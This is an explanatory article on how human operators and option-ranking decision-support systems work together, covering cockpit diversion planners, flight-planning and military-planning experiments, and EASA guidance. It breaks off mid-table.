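# Joint problem solving between human operators and decision-support systems that propose ranked options

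## Ranked options, operator input and two-way communication

A decision-support system is software that proposes or evaluates options for a person making a decision. Pilots, military planners and doctors use such systems. The systems commonly generate several solutions, estimate how well each would work and rank them. The operator, who uses the system and is responsible for the decision, often has facts and priorities that the software lacks. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have debated since the 1980s how best to combine operator and software.

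Suppose a passenger has a heart attack on a night flight, and the system recommends the nearest airport with a long runway and a hospital close by. The captain has just heard another crew say on the radio that snow ploughs will be on that runway for the next half hour, which isn't in the system's data. The captain can ignore the recommendation and will probably land safely somewhere else. But to choose well among the remaining airports, the captain has to compare them again, and the software that could do this quickly still assumes the runway is open.

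### The proposal loop

The system in this cockpit first generates courses of action. A course of action is a complete candidate plan, such as an airport and a route to it or, in a military headquarters, a sequence of tasks and the units to carry them out. The system then removes options that don't meet constraints such as the fuel on board. It gives each remaining option an effectiveness estimate, which is a score or probability for how well the option would achieve the goal. The estimate may come from a formula, a statistical model of past cases or a simulation. Military planners also use wargaming, which means playing a plan out move by move against an opponent's responses. The system ranks the options by their estimates, the operator adds any missing information, and the system recomputes. They can repeat these steps until the operator decides. A system is semi-autonomous if it does part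 of this unprompted, for example by starting the search for airports as soon as an engine fails.

The simplest way to rank is a weighted sum. Each option *a* gets a value *x* between 0 and 1 on every criterion, each criterion gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1:

score(*a*) = *w*₁·*x*₁(*a*) + *w*₂·*x*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ·*x*ₙ(*a*)

Some invented numbers show it at work, with two criteria and three airports.

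| Airport | Speed of reaching a hospital (weight 0.6) | Landing conditions (weight 0.4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| East | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| South | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

North wins narrowly. The captain then enters the news about the ploughs, which lowers North's value for speed from 0.9 to, say, 0.3 and its score to 0.46. The order becomes East, South, North. By entering one fact, the captain gets a new comparison of all three options, which also shows that East beats South by a fair margin.

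### Six kinds of operator input

Operator input is whatever the person adds to the loop. Each of its six kinds changes a different part of the computation.

| Operator input | Example from the cockpit | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ploughs are on the runway at North | The estimates |
| Constraint | Only airports with de-icing equipment | The constraints, and so which options survive |
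| Change of priorities | Landing conditions matter more than speed | The weights |
| Edit | East, but by a route south of the storm | The option set: an altered plan replaces a listed one and needs a new estimate |
| Rival option | The air force base that the system left out | The option set: a new plan joins the list |
| Veto | Anywhere except North | The final choice |

It matters which kind of input an interface accepts. Suppose nobody can land at North for half an hour, and the captain wants to move it off the top of the list, but the interface offers only sliders for the weights. (NASA's diversion planner has adjustable weights among its controls.) If the captain shifts the weights to 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for landing conditions, East moves into first place with 0.82, but North still comes second with 0.78, ahead of South with 0.76. Because the captain had to express a fact as a priority,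 the system still ranks the options as if North's runway were open, and it now uses weights the captain never wanted.

A veto is the easiest input to give and the least informative. A captain might reject North because of a closed runway, doubts about the local hospital or simple preference, and each reason would affect the other scores differently. The veto doesn't record which reason applied, so the software keeps recommending North to the next crew even though this captain avoided it.

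Operators can also test an input before committing to it by using a what-if query, which asks the system to recompute the outcome under a changed assumption or plan. For example, the captain could ask what happens if the ploughs finish in ten minutes. If North then returns to the top of the ranking, calling its control tower is worth the captain's time.

### Calibration, brittleness and over-reliance

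How far an operator should defer to a system's estimates depends partly on their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a hundred diversions a 90 per cent chance of going well, about ninety of them should go well. The weighted scores above cannot be calibrated in this way because they only put the options in order. A score of 0.82 for an airport does not mean that a diversion there has an 82 per cent chance of going well.

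Good calibration holds only on average across many cases, so a captain can be right to overrule a well-calibrated system. About ten of those hundred diversions go badly, and a captain who has heard about the ploughs has good reason to think that tonight's would be one of them.

A system is brittle if it tends to fail when something it does not model matters. *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, a set of slides by Jay Shively (2021) of NASA's Ames Research Center, describes brittle automation as working well for a range of situations but needing a person to handle the boundary conditions. The system often cannot detect these conditions itself. For example, North scores 0.82 whether or not there are ploughs on the runway.

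Operators can easily over-rely on the system and accept a wrong proposal, which is also called automation bias. They can also reject a correct one. Reducing one mistake can increase the other, since anything that encourages operators to challenge a system will also lead them to challenge some correct proposals.

### What makes communication two-way

Shively, Coppin and Lachter describe four requirements for two-way communication between a person and an automated system: a shared channel, a shared language, timing and symmetry.

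The channel between operator and software has to carry messages both ways. If a display shows a captain the ranked options, the captain also needs a way to tell the software that ploughs have closed a runway. A message can be a slider setting or a line on a map, provided it means the same thing to the captain as it does in the software's model. Software that has no variable for runway closures cannot use a report of one. Messages also have to arrive while the plan can still be changed, and preferably when the captain is not busy landing. Communication is symmetric when each side can inform, question and answer the other, and can change its proposal as a result.

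Two-way communication differs from transparency in being symmetric. Transparency means showing the operator the factors, reasons and uncertainty behind a proposal. A transparent system would show the captain that North's score assumes an open runway. The captain could then spot the error, but transparency alone would not correct the ranking.

Shively, Coppin and Lachter argue that two-way communication makes systems less brittle. Brittle failures come from factors outside the system's model, which the operator often knows about. An operator who can enter this information can keep the system's estimates useful in situations the designers did not foresee. They also argue that two-way communication builds shared awareness, because each correction removes a difference between the operator's understanding of the situation and the software's data.

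This is plausible, but Shively, Coppin and Lachter argue for it without testing it. Shively made an earlier version of the argument in *Bi-Directional Communication* (2016), a presentation to a NATO research group. The presentation listed brittleness, miscalibrated trust and lack of mode awareness (an operator losing track of which setting the automation is in) as known problems, and described teaming between people and automation as essential for improving them. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021) argues similarly, from a practitioner's point of view, that the better people and software agents can understand one another's limits, inputs and context, the better they can work together.

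The argument could fail in several places. The operator has to know the missing fact, realise that the software lacks it, and enter it in time. The operator can also be mistaken. If the captain misheard the radio and the ploughs are at another airport, the exchange turns a correct ranking into a wrong one, and the recalculated score makes the error look credible.

Shively's 2021 slides list two-way communication as one of five principles, along with transparency, an operator-directed interface, shared situation awareness and meaningful human control. This creates another difficulty in testing the idea, because engineers who build all five into one cockpit and find that the combination helps will not know which principles were responsible.

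### Cooperation and collaboration in European aviation guidance

Regulators have started to write such exchanges into guidance, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). The paper sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the operator (EASA's term is "end user") makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions by itself, but the operator keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved at all.

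EASA divides Level 2 into human-AI cooperation (Level 2A) and human-AI collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the system helps the operator reach the operator's own goal, following a division of tasks that its designers fixed in advance. It gives feedback on its decisions and actions but does not need shared awareness of the situation, and EASA says communication "is not a paramount capability". In collaboration, the operator and the system pursue a shared goal and work out solutions jointly. They share awareness of the situation and can change strategy and reassign tasks as they go, and EASA considers communication paramount. In EASA's example of shared work, the system controls speed during a descent, using throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim.

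Among the design objectives for collaboration are several that match the loop closely. The system should be able to:

- recognise that the operator's strategy is suboptimal and propose a better one with reasons, stating the outcome in terms such as time, workload and route miles
- process a rejection from the operator and act on it
- in an abnormal situation, share its diagnosis and then act on arguments that the operator puts forward
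- modify its own representation of the situation at the operator's request
- evaluate a solution that the operator proposes.

On paper, EASA asks for nearly the whole exchange, since a rejection is a veto, an argument usually contains a fact or a constraint, and the last item covers rival options.

For abnormal situations, EASA explains at length how a system should identify a fault, trace its cause and report the consequences, but it devotes only one sentence to the requirement to act on the operator's arguments. It leaves the applicant to decide how much an argument should change the system's estimate and when the system should keep its original proposal. EASA also admits that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

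According to EASA, spoken natural language saves the operator from learning a special syntax but increases the chance of misunderstanding, and a misinterpretation can add workload and frustration. A long explanation takes effort to absorb and loses its value in an emergency, while a terse one may leave out information the operator needs. EASA wants the length of explanations to depend on the situation, the operator's expertise and the operator's trust in the system.

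The levels also tie communication to delegation, which suits advisory systems poorly. The system in the opening example only recommends, so it is at Level 1, but the exchange its captain needs is among the objectives for Level 2B. There is no technical reason for this link, since software could take in facts and rival options and return counter-proposals with reasons without operating any controls.

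Issue 02 is still the latest settled version, and neither it nor Proposed Issue 03 is binding. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation directors (EASA, 2026). According to the notice announcing it (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and comments were due by 12 August. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* lists it as "Proposed Issue 3", next to a document for comments and responses.

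EASA is developing binding rules separately. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them as of September. Ryan also described FOR-DEC AI, one of the products coming to this market. Made by Kairós Aeroespacial, it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. EASA chose it as one of ten finalists from fifty entries in a competition. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the software makes its reasoning traceable to the crew. This promised transparency covers only communication from the system to the crew.

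### Teammate or tool

EASA's paper predicts that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". Many researchers object to the word. The best known is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who gives three objections in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*. The first is that "Computers are not responsible participants, neither legally nor morally." The second is that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do well. Shneiderman cites a team that built a rescue robot to describe its camera images to the operators in text messages, although the video would have given them more information faster. The third is that creativity belongs to the human operators, who should also be able to fix and extend their systems. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", powerful devices under human control, such as the da Vinci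 surgical robot.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) collects replies to the tool camp. Critics say that the tool camp confuses two ideas, a machine that works with people on interdependent problems and a machine that is as capable as a person. Only the second idea invites designers to imitate people. Search dogs and their handlers, for example, have long worked as teams without anyone expecting the dogs to resemble human colleagues. Critics also find the tool camp's favourite examples (digital cameras, GPS devices, surgical robots) too simple to represent complex work that demands a lot of thought. This second reply has some force for systems that rank options, because they propose plans that an operator might want to dispute, and a camera does not.

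*Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) takes a position in between, accepting AI as both an assistive tool and a collaborative teammate, provided that the teammate never takes control of the system away from a person. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) still presents the two metaphors as rival design philosophies. According to the paper, the teammate leads to conversation and shared goals, but also to unclear responsibility and a risk of automation bias, while the supertool leads to predictable results and clear human agency.

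Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Shneiderman's point about responsibility is compatible with everything EASA asks for at Level 2, where the operator stays accountable. The point about imitation counts against chatty interfaces but not against two-way communication in general. For example, a captain who marks a runway as closed on a map and gets a new ranking back has had a quick exchange with the software.

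The camps do disagree about who may start the exchange. McCarthy quotes a summary of the tool view, "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution", in which the person initiates. EASA's objectives for collaboration include a system that detects poor decision-making in a time-critical situation and alerts the operator without being asked. A designer has to choose between these approaches, and which is better is an empirical question, because an interruption may help a hurried captain correct a mistake or distract one who was already right.

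McCarthy also describes a third school, which drops both labels and studies the "joint activity" of people and machines. It analyzes the team as a whole and treats the team's performance as the critical variable. The idea goes back to David Woods, who argued in 1985 that people and machines have partial and overlapping expertise, and that integrating it can give better results than either achieves alone. The third school's position is the most useful of the three for judging two-way communication, because it at least defines what to measure.

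### A comparison that would count as evidence

Joint performance is how well a person and a system do together, compared with each alone. McCarthy found few measured cases in which the pair did better, and gives one from chemistry. In a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues, human chemists trying to identify compounds with certain properties were right about 66 per cent of the time and the machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent.

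A pair can therefore outperform both of its members, but this does not show that an exchange between them produced the gain. McCarthy describes the chemists guiding the machine, which is operator input but not two-way communication. Combining two judges who make different mistakes can improve accuracy even if they never communicate.

To isolate the effect of two-way communication, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the system fixed. Two groups of operators work with the same option generator, estimates, display and amount of time. One group can enter facts, constraints, priorities, edits and rival options and get a recomputed answer. The other sees the same ranking and reasons but can only accept or reject. If the first group also had a clearer screen or more time, either could explain its success. A stronger system can also produce the same benefit without two-way communication. For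 example, if the report of the snow ploughs had reached the software by data link, the captain would have got the right ranking without any exchange.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much, because the exchange will almost certainly look good if the operator always holds a fact that the software lacks. The experiment therefore also needs cases in which the software's data are complete and its first choice is correct, to measure how often the exchange leads operators to reject a correct answer. If Shively, Coppin and Lachter are right about brittleness, the exchange should improve decisions when the software lacks a fact and do little harm when its data are complete.

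The score should reflect whether the crew chose the best available airport, judged by the outcome or by experts who do not know which group the crew was in. Ratings of trust, workload and satisfaction are also worth collecting, but a crew can feel well informed and like the software and still choose the wrong airport.

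## An airline flight-planning experiment on who proposes first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute four flights around storms using a planning program. The program found sensible routes for three of the flights. For the other, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it recommended flying between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

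Every pilot had the same maps, weather data and fuel calculations. The experiment varied whether the program could suggest routes, and whether it did so before the pilot asked. The study is old, run on a Macintosh, and planning software has advanced since then. Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that some dispatchers, who plan flights from an airline's operations centre, now use AI software that sifts weather and congestion data faster than a person can. But designers of such tools still have to decide when the software should show its suggestion.

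### Three versions of the Flight Planning Testbed

Crews change route after take-off because of storms, congestion, closed runways or sick passengers. The pilot chooses a sequence of navigational fixes (named points on the map) and the altitudes to fly between them, so there are very many possible routes. The Flight Planning Testbed showed the aircraft and its route on a map, with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It could store up to four routes at once and calculated the arrival time, remaining fuel and most economical altitudes for each.

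Layton and colleagues built three versions of it:

- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on one fix after another to draw a route, and the program calculated the rest.
- The constraints version added a search tool. The pilot set a limit on turbulence, a limit on precipitation and a destination, and the program found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools, but the program also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. For this first proposal it assumed no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination.

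All three versions allowed what-if queries, such as how much fuel a detour to the north would leave. Pilots could draw alternative routes, and those with the search tool could change the constraints, but none could give the program new information. A pilot who doubted the forecast could draw a more cautious route, but the program would still search as if the forecast were right.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Layton and colleagues assigned ten of them at random to each version and spent about half of each three-hour session on training. The pilots then worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. The researchers told those using the automatic version that they could accept the suggested route, keep the original or develop their own.

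| Flight | Pilots counted | Sketching (of 10) | Constraints (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Took the program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the program's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north, as the program suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

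### Where the suggestions helped

On the flight from Oakland, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, and their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketching group never opened the wind display. Only three pilots in the constraints group opened it, but the program still led nearly all of that group north. The difference in routes between the versions was statistically significant (p < 0.044).

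On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, and 18 of the 20 who had the search tool took exactly the route the program found. Most of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose a path farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one waypoint. Pilots drawing the route had to choose the next leg from there, so they zoomed in and saw that the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm, which prompted them to consider what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and accepted it.

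Both routes were acceptable, so neither group made a mistake. The sketching pilots had considered more options, and four of them drew detours on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did. This also had a drawback, since two of them left the original route too late and burned extra fuel. Layton and colleagues had not predicted that the sketching group would be more cautious on this flight. They admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

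### The poor suggestion

The flight to San Antonio was harder. Storms were scattered over a large area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program's eastern route ran between two severe storm cells that might grow and merge, as summer storms in Texas often do. A western route was better, although it had some turbulence towards the end. The program could find this route if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, but the automatic version's default limits ruled it out.

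Of the ten pilots in each group, one in the sketching group, three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this split. The chi-square test they used for the routes on the first two flights gives a p-value of about 0.30 here, so differences at least this large would turn up in about three experiments out of ten even if the versions had no effect. The groups are too small to settle whether the version affected the pilots' choice.

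The automatic group explored more on this flight than the other groups did. Nine of its ten pilots drew up routes of more than one kind, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group, a significant difference (p < 0.022). These pilots did not accept the suggestion blindly, but four of them still chose it.

Several participants chose the eastern route in the same way. After seeing it suggested, they came up with a western alternative, found turbulence on the last third of it and rejected it. They had no other candidate in mind, so they went back to the eastern route. They had looked for faults in the western route but hadn't asked what would happen on the eastern route if the storms grew. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

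The early suggestion therefore did harm in two ways. It gave pilots a complete route, so they skipped the leg-by-leg choices that had made the sketching pilots question the forecast. It also gave them a route to fall back on, so any alternative had to be better, and a single flaw was enough to rule it out. The comparison was probably also biased toward the suggested route. The program had picked the eastern route because it had no forecast turbulence, so that route was bound to do well when a pilot compared routes by forecast turbulence. A pilot in the constraints group dealt with the same turbulence by raising the altitude of one leg, and he kept the western route.

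Layton and colleagues object to calling all this over-reliance. The label describes the outcome accurately enough, but it doesn't identify what a designer should change.

Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route never saw a suggestion. He picked each leg to avoid the nearest storm and ended up going east without ever comparing the eastern and western routes. Another sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots also planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current weather, apparently without noticing which map was on the screen.

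A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, covers an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can change how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

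That conclusion combines two questions. The sketching version never showed a computer-made route, so comparing it with the automatic version tests both whether suggestions matter and when they should appear. The closest test of timing alone is between the constraints and automatic versions, which differed by one pilot on the San Antonio flight. The experiment also counts against the idea that more ways of giving input are enough to protect an operator from a brittle system. The automatic group had all the tools the other pilots had and used them a good deal, but the program did not indicate that the forecast was uncertain, and most of the pilots who took the eastern route did not mention it.

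### When there is no best route

On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the shortest detour passed north of an isolated storm, but the storm was drifting north-east and pilots normally try to fly upwind of thunderstorms. The southern detour took about three minutes longer and used 2 per cent more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the added safety was worth it.

Layton and colleagues could not say which choice was right, because the pilots differed in how they weighed fuel against risk or how they expected the storm to behave. They used this result to argue that operators should always be able to build their own alternatives, even when the system offers some. In this case too, more pilots chose the program's route in the automatic group (seven) than in each of the other groups (five), but the difference was not significant.

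### Weasel and the missing enemy plans

A later experiment tested whether the same thing happens in military planning. It used Weasel, a program that helps intelligence analysts work out what an enemy might do. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report that even experts among the analysts they observed overlooked relevant enemy plans. The analysts found it hard to consider every possibility while keeping all the constraints in mind, and they sometimes held on to an assumption after the situation had changed.

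Weasel generates enemy courses of action. Each one assigns enemy units to positions and gives them roles, such as defending, delaying or waiting in reserve. The positions are the points where avenues of approach (corridors that troops can move through) cross lines of defensible terrain. The analyst enters whether the enemy is attacking or defending, what units it has, how far it has probably advanced and where its main defence probably lies. The analyst can also switch three assumptions about enemy behaviour on or off, including the assumption that the enemy will cover every avenue of approach. Weasel then lists every arrangement that fits, and in one worked example it listed six.

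The analyst can drag units to new positions, or test a what-if by changing an assumption and running Weasel again. Analysts can read but not change Weasel's fixed rules, such as the rule that the leading unit on an avenue must be there to delay or defend. The analyst chooses among the listed plans, and Weasel doesn't search for plans that are unlikely but especially dangerous.

Hayes and colleagues tested Weasel on 18 people from the US Army and Air Force. They counted five as experts, with at least six years of military experience, and 13 as intermediates. Each participant worked through three scenarios, using a different method for each:

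- Method A: write a set of enemy plans by hand, look at Weasel's set, and choose one set or the other.
- Method B: write a set by hand, look at Weasel's, and revise.
- Method C: look at Weasel's set first, then write one.

In the third scenario, Weasel's list was deliberately missing every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Two evaluators with Army experience scored all the sets from 1 to 10, and their scores correlated at 0.90 or more in each scenario.

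Sets produced with Weasel's help scored higher on average than sets produced without it (p = 0.018). The gain was clear for the intermediates (p = 0.0002) and not significant for the experts, although five experts are too few to show much. With Weasel, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly. Some of the improvement may have come from participants taking a second look at the problem, since in methods A and B they always wrote their unaided set first.

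The incomplete list did less harm than the eastern route. Weasel's set for that scenario scored very poorly, but the participants' average score did not fall when they used it. Some participants repeated its omission. Hayes and colleagues put the number at three in one sentence and five in the next, compared with one participant who made the same omission working by hand. Three of the five were experts, so experience did not obviously protect against the error.

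According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning researchers had found that people were less likely to adopt a flawed suggestion if they explored the problem first. The Weasel experiment showed no such benefit, as four of the five participants who repeated Weasel's omission had written their own plans before seeing Weasel's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three methods had participants write their own plans first. If participants were spread evenly over the methods, chance alone would put three or four of the five in that group. Method A also made participants choose between whole sets of plans, so anyone who preferred Weasel's set had to accept its omission.

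Hayes and colleagues suspect that an incomplete list is a less dangerous failure than a single risky recommendation. That seems right for this task, because an analyst who notices a missing plan can add it and keep the rest of the list, whereas a pilot who doubts a suggested route has to find another one.

### Proposing, critiquing or waiting to be asked

A system that proposes first saves the operator most of the search. On the Oakland flight, every pilot in the automatic group found the faster side of the storm. Layton and colleagues do not report how long the pilots took to decide, but two of the sketching pilots each made six attempts at a route to San Antonio, which would be a serious burden in an emergency. However, operators who see a proposal early may look at fewer alternatives when the problem seems easy, and may judge them unfairly when it is hard.

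In the flight-planning experiment, having the system propose a route only when asked worked out much the same as having it propose first. Pilots in the constraints group often asked for a route after a brief look at the weather, which put them in nearly the same position as the automatic group. On the San Antonio flight, the constraints group explored the least. A designer could make the operator commit to a plan before the search tool becomes available (doctors who consult a language model about a diagnosis face a similar choice of order). This would take extra time on every problem, including those where the system was right, and the Weasel results give no reason to expect much benefit.

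The third possibility is a critiquing system, which lets the operator propose first. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes how such a system reviews the operator's plan against the known circumstances, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. The sketching version did part of this by calculating the fuel and time for each route a pilot drew, but it never warned pilots about headwinds or offered a better route. A critiquing system could have done either for the four pilots who went south from Oakland.

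DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, argues that critics suit open-ended problems because they can work with limited knowledge. A program can warn that a route passes too close to a growing storm without being able to plan the whole flight. A critic's usefulness depends on its checks, though. Neither experiment tested a critic, but one that treated the forecast as reliable, as the Testbed did, would have objected to the turbulence on the western route to San Antonio and found nothing wrong with the eastern one. The operator also still has to do the initial search, and may never learn of a better option unless the critic can generate it.

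Layton and colleagues suggest a fourth arrangement, in which the program works out the best route on each side of the storm and shows them together. The pilot would benefit from the program's search but would still have to study the weather to choose. They warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, and some of Weasel's users did overlook what its list left out.

Choosing among these designs depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Four pilots lost about eight minutes each by working without suggestions on the Oakland flight, but accepting a suggestion on the San Antonio flight meant flying between two severe thunderstorms. Layton and colleagues picked the San Antonio flight because they knew the program would do badly on it, so their results can't show how common such flights are.

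## NASA's diversion planner and its adjustable weights

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends airports when an airliner has to divert, and its operator can change how much medical care, fuel or arrival time counts in the ranking. Pilots using the Flight Planning Testbed could limit the turbulence and rain on a route, but they could not tell the program what mattered most on a particular flight.

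The planner came out of research into flying airliners with one pilot on board instead of two. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues write that automation and an operator on the ground would support the single pilot. The operator works much like an airline dispatcher, following up to 30 aircraft and helping any that get into trouble.

### How the planner scores airports

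The planner collects weather reports, runway data, terrain and the aircraft's position and condition. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes how it rates each airport on factors such as risk, fuel, distance and facilities, then combines the ratings into an overall score. The paper doesn't give the formula for combining them. The risk estimates derive from an older NASA program for damaged aircraft, the Emergency Landing Planner. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, published by Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues in 2009, gives that program's arithmetic.

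That program multiplies probabilities. If *p* is the chance of keeping control over one nautical mile, the chance over *D* miles is *p* to the power *D*. Bad weather lowers *p* by a factor of 0.9 for each step of severity, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). An undamaged aircraft in an extreme thunderstorm therefore has a chance of about 0.59 per mile, and about 0.35 over two miles. Turns are risky for a damaged aircraft, so each one adds another factor:

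P(route) = P(turn)^*T* × P(leg 1) × P(leg 2) × …

expected deaths en route = people on board × (1 − P(route))

*T* is the number of turns. The program makes similar calculations for the approach and the landing. It counts people living under the approach path as well as those on board, and assigns a higher landing risk where emergency services are poor. It then lists the airports from lowest to highest risk.

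When factors are multiplied, a single bad one can rule an airport out. If the cloud is too low for the approach, the chance of completing it is zero, and a long runway can't compensate. In a weighted sum, a good hospital can make up for a longer flight. A planner for medical diversions needs some of that flexibility, but it shouldn't let its operator accept a runway that is too short in exchange for other advantages.

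Meuleau and colleagues chose several of these numbers by judgement, including the 0.9. They meant the results only as a rough way to order the options, not as figures to show pilots.

### Plays and sliders

When an aircraft gets into trouble, the operator selects a "play", a prepared plan for one kind of event that divides the work between operator and software. The ground station in Brandt and colleagues' study had 13 plays. Selecting the medical emergency play starts an airport search whose preset weights favour medical care and arrival time. It also opens a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue.

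The planner returns several airports in ranked order, with a table of the factors behind each recommendation. For example, the table gives distance in nautical miles, whereas an earlier version gave a score. Sliders above the table show the weights. An operator who thinks arrival time matters more than the preset weights imply can move the sliders and run the query again. The operator can also ask about an airport the planner left out and get its risk ratings and a route. Once the operator and pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the new route to the aircraft.

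In Brandt and colleagues' example, the medical play ranks Cheyenne first because its airport is three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the runway.

If the planner uses a simple weighted sum, the sliders could reverse that order. In an invented example, Cheyenne scores 0.9 for medical care and 0.5 for time, while Denver scores 0.6 and 0.9.

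| Weight on medical care | Weight on time | Cheyenne | Denver | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 | Cheyenne |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.81 | Denver |

To find where the order flips, call the medical weight *w* and set the two scores equal:

0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Cheyenne ranks first above that value and Denver ranks first below it. An operator who would set the medical weight anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 can stop adjusting it, since Cheyenne ranks first throughout that range. An operator undecided between 0.5 and 0.6 has a close decision, and the ranking alone doesn't show how close.

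When the operator changes the weights, the planner recalculates, but it doesn't give reasons for its original weights or prompt the operator to explain the change. Brandt and colleagues say that the operator can "negotiate" with the system in this way, which overstates the interaction.

### What the weights leave out

Suppose a dispatcher learns by phone that Cheyenne's trauma centre is turning patients away. The controls Brandt and colleagues describe don't let the dispatcher lower Cheyenne's rating for medical care. Like the captain with the snow ploughs, the dispatcher could only account for this by changing the priorities.

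Some airports can't reach the top of the ranking at any slider setting. If Pueblo rates 0.5 for medical care and 0.4 for time, Denver rates higher on both and will rank above it whatever the weights. A dispatcher might still have a good reason to choose Pueblo, such as a specialist there who already treats the passenger.

Adding up weighted ratings can also mean that a good compromise never ranks first. If Colorado Springs is rated 0.7 on both factors, it offers better medical care than Denver and a shorter flight than Cheyenne, and it scores 0.70 under any weights. But the higher-scoring of Cheyenne and Denver never falls below about 0.73. An operator who wants an airport that is reasonably good on both factors therefore has to look further down the list. A different formula could avoid this.

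The operator can enter one kind of fact by choosing a play. For example, the operator chooses the medical play to tell the planner that someone on board is ill. Plays are prepared for 13 situations, and the operator has to rely on the sliders and the ratings on request for everything else.

### Faster decisions with the older planner

NASA tested the Emergency Landing Planner in a full-motion simulator before it built the ground station. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, reports that five teams of professional airline pilots flew 16 runs each, with wing or tail damage in mild or severe weather. Depending on the run, they had the planner, a ranked list without routes, or a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length.

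In severe weather, pilots generally decided faster with the planner than with the plain list, which required them to check one airport after another. In a few hard cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the list and four or five with the planner. In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and easy to find. The pilots preferred having it anyway and felt that it reduced their workload.

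Meuleau and colleagues warn that five teams are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that the pilots grew familiar with the scenarios. Still, faster planning saved a quarter of an hour, which is a large benefit in a damaged aircraft. The pilots could edit a recommended route, but the experiment didn't include a condition where they couldn't.

### When the pilot knows more than the planner

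*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) is the most informative early study on two-way communication. Twelve commercial pilots read through six diversions on presentation slides and ranked the airports for each. In three cases, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots knew something the planner didn't, such as that a passenger was ill, so the planner's ranking was not the best.

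Ho and colleagues also varied the explanation. Pilots saw the basic data alone, the data plus the probability of landing at the first attempt, or both plus the reasons behind that probability. The airports appeared in random order, so pilots couldn't copy the planner's list. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the cases in which the pilots knew more, it also shows how closely each pilot's ranking matched one pooled from all the pilots' answers.

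| | Basic data | With probability | With reasons |
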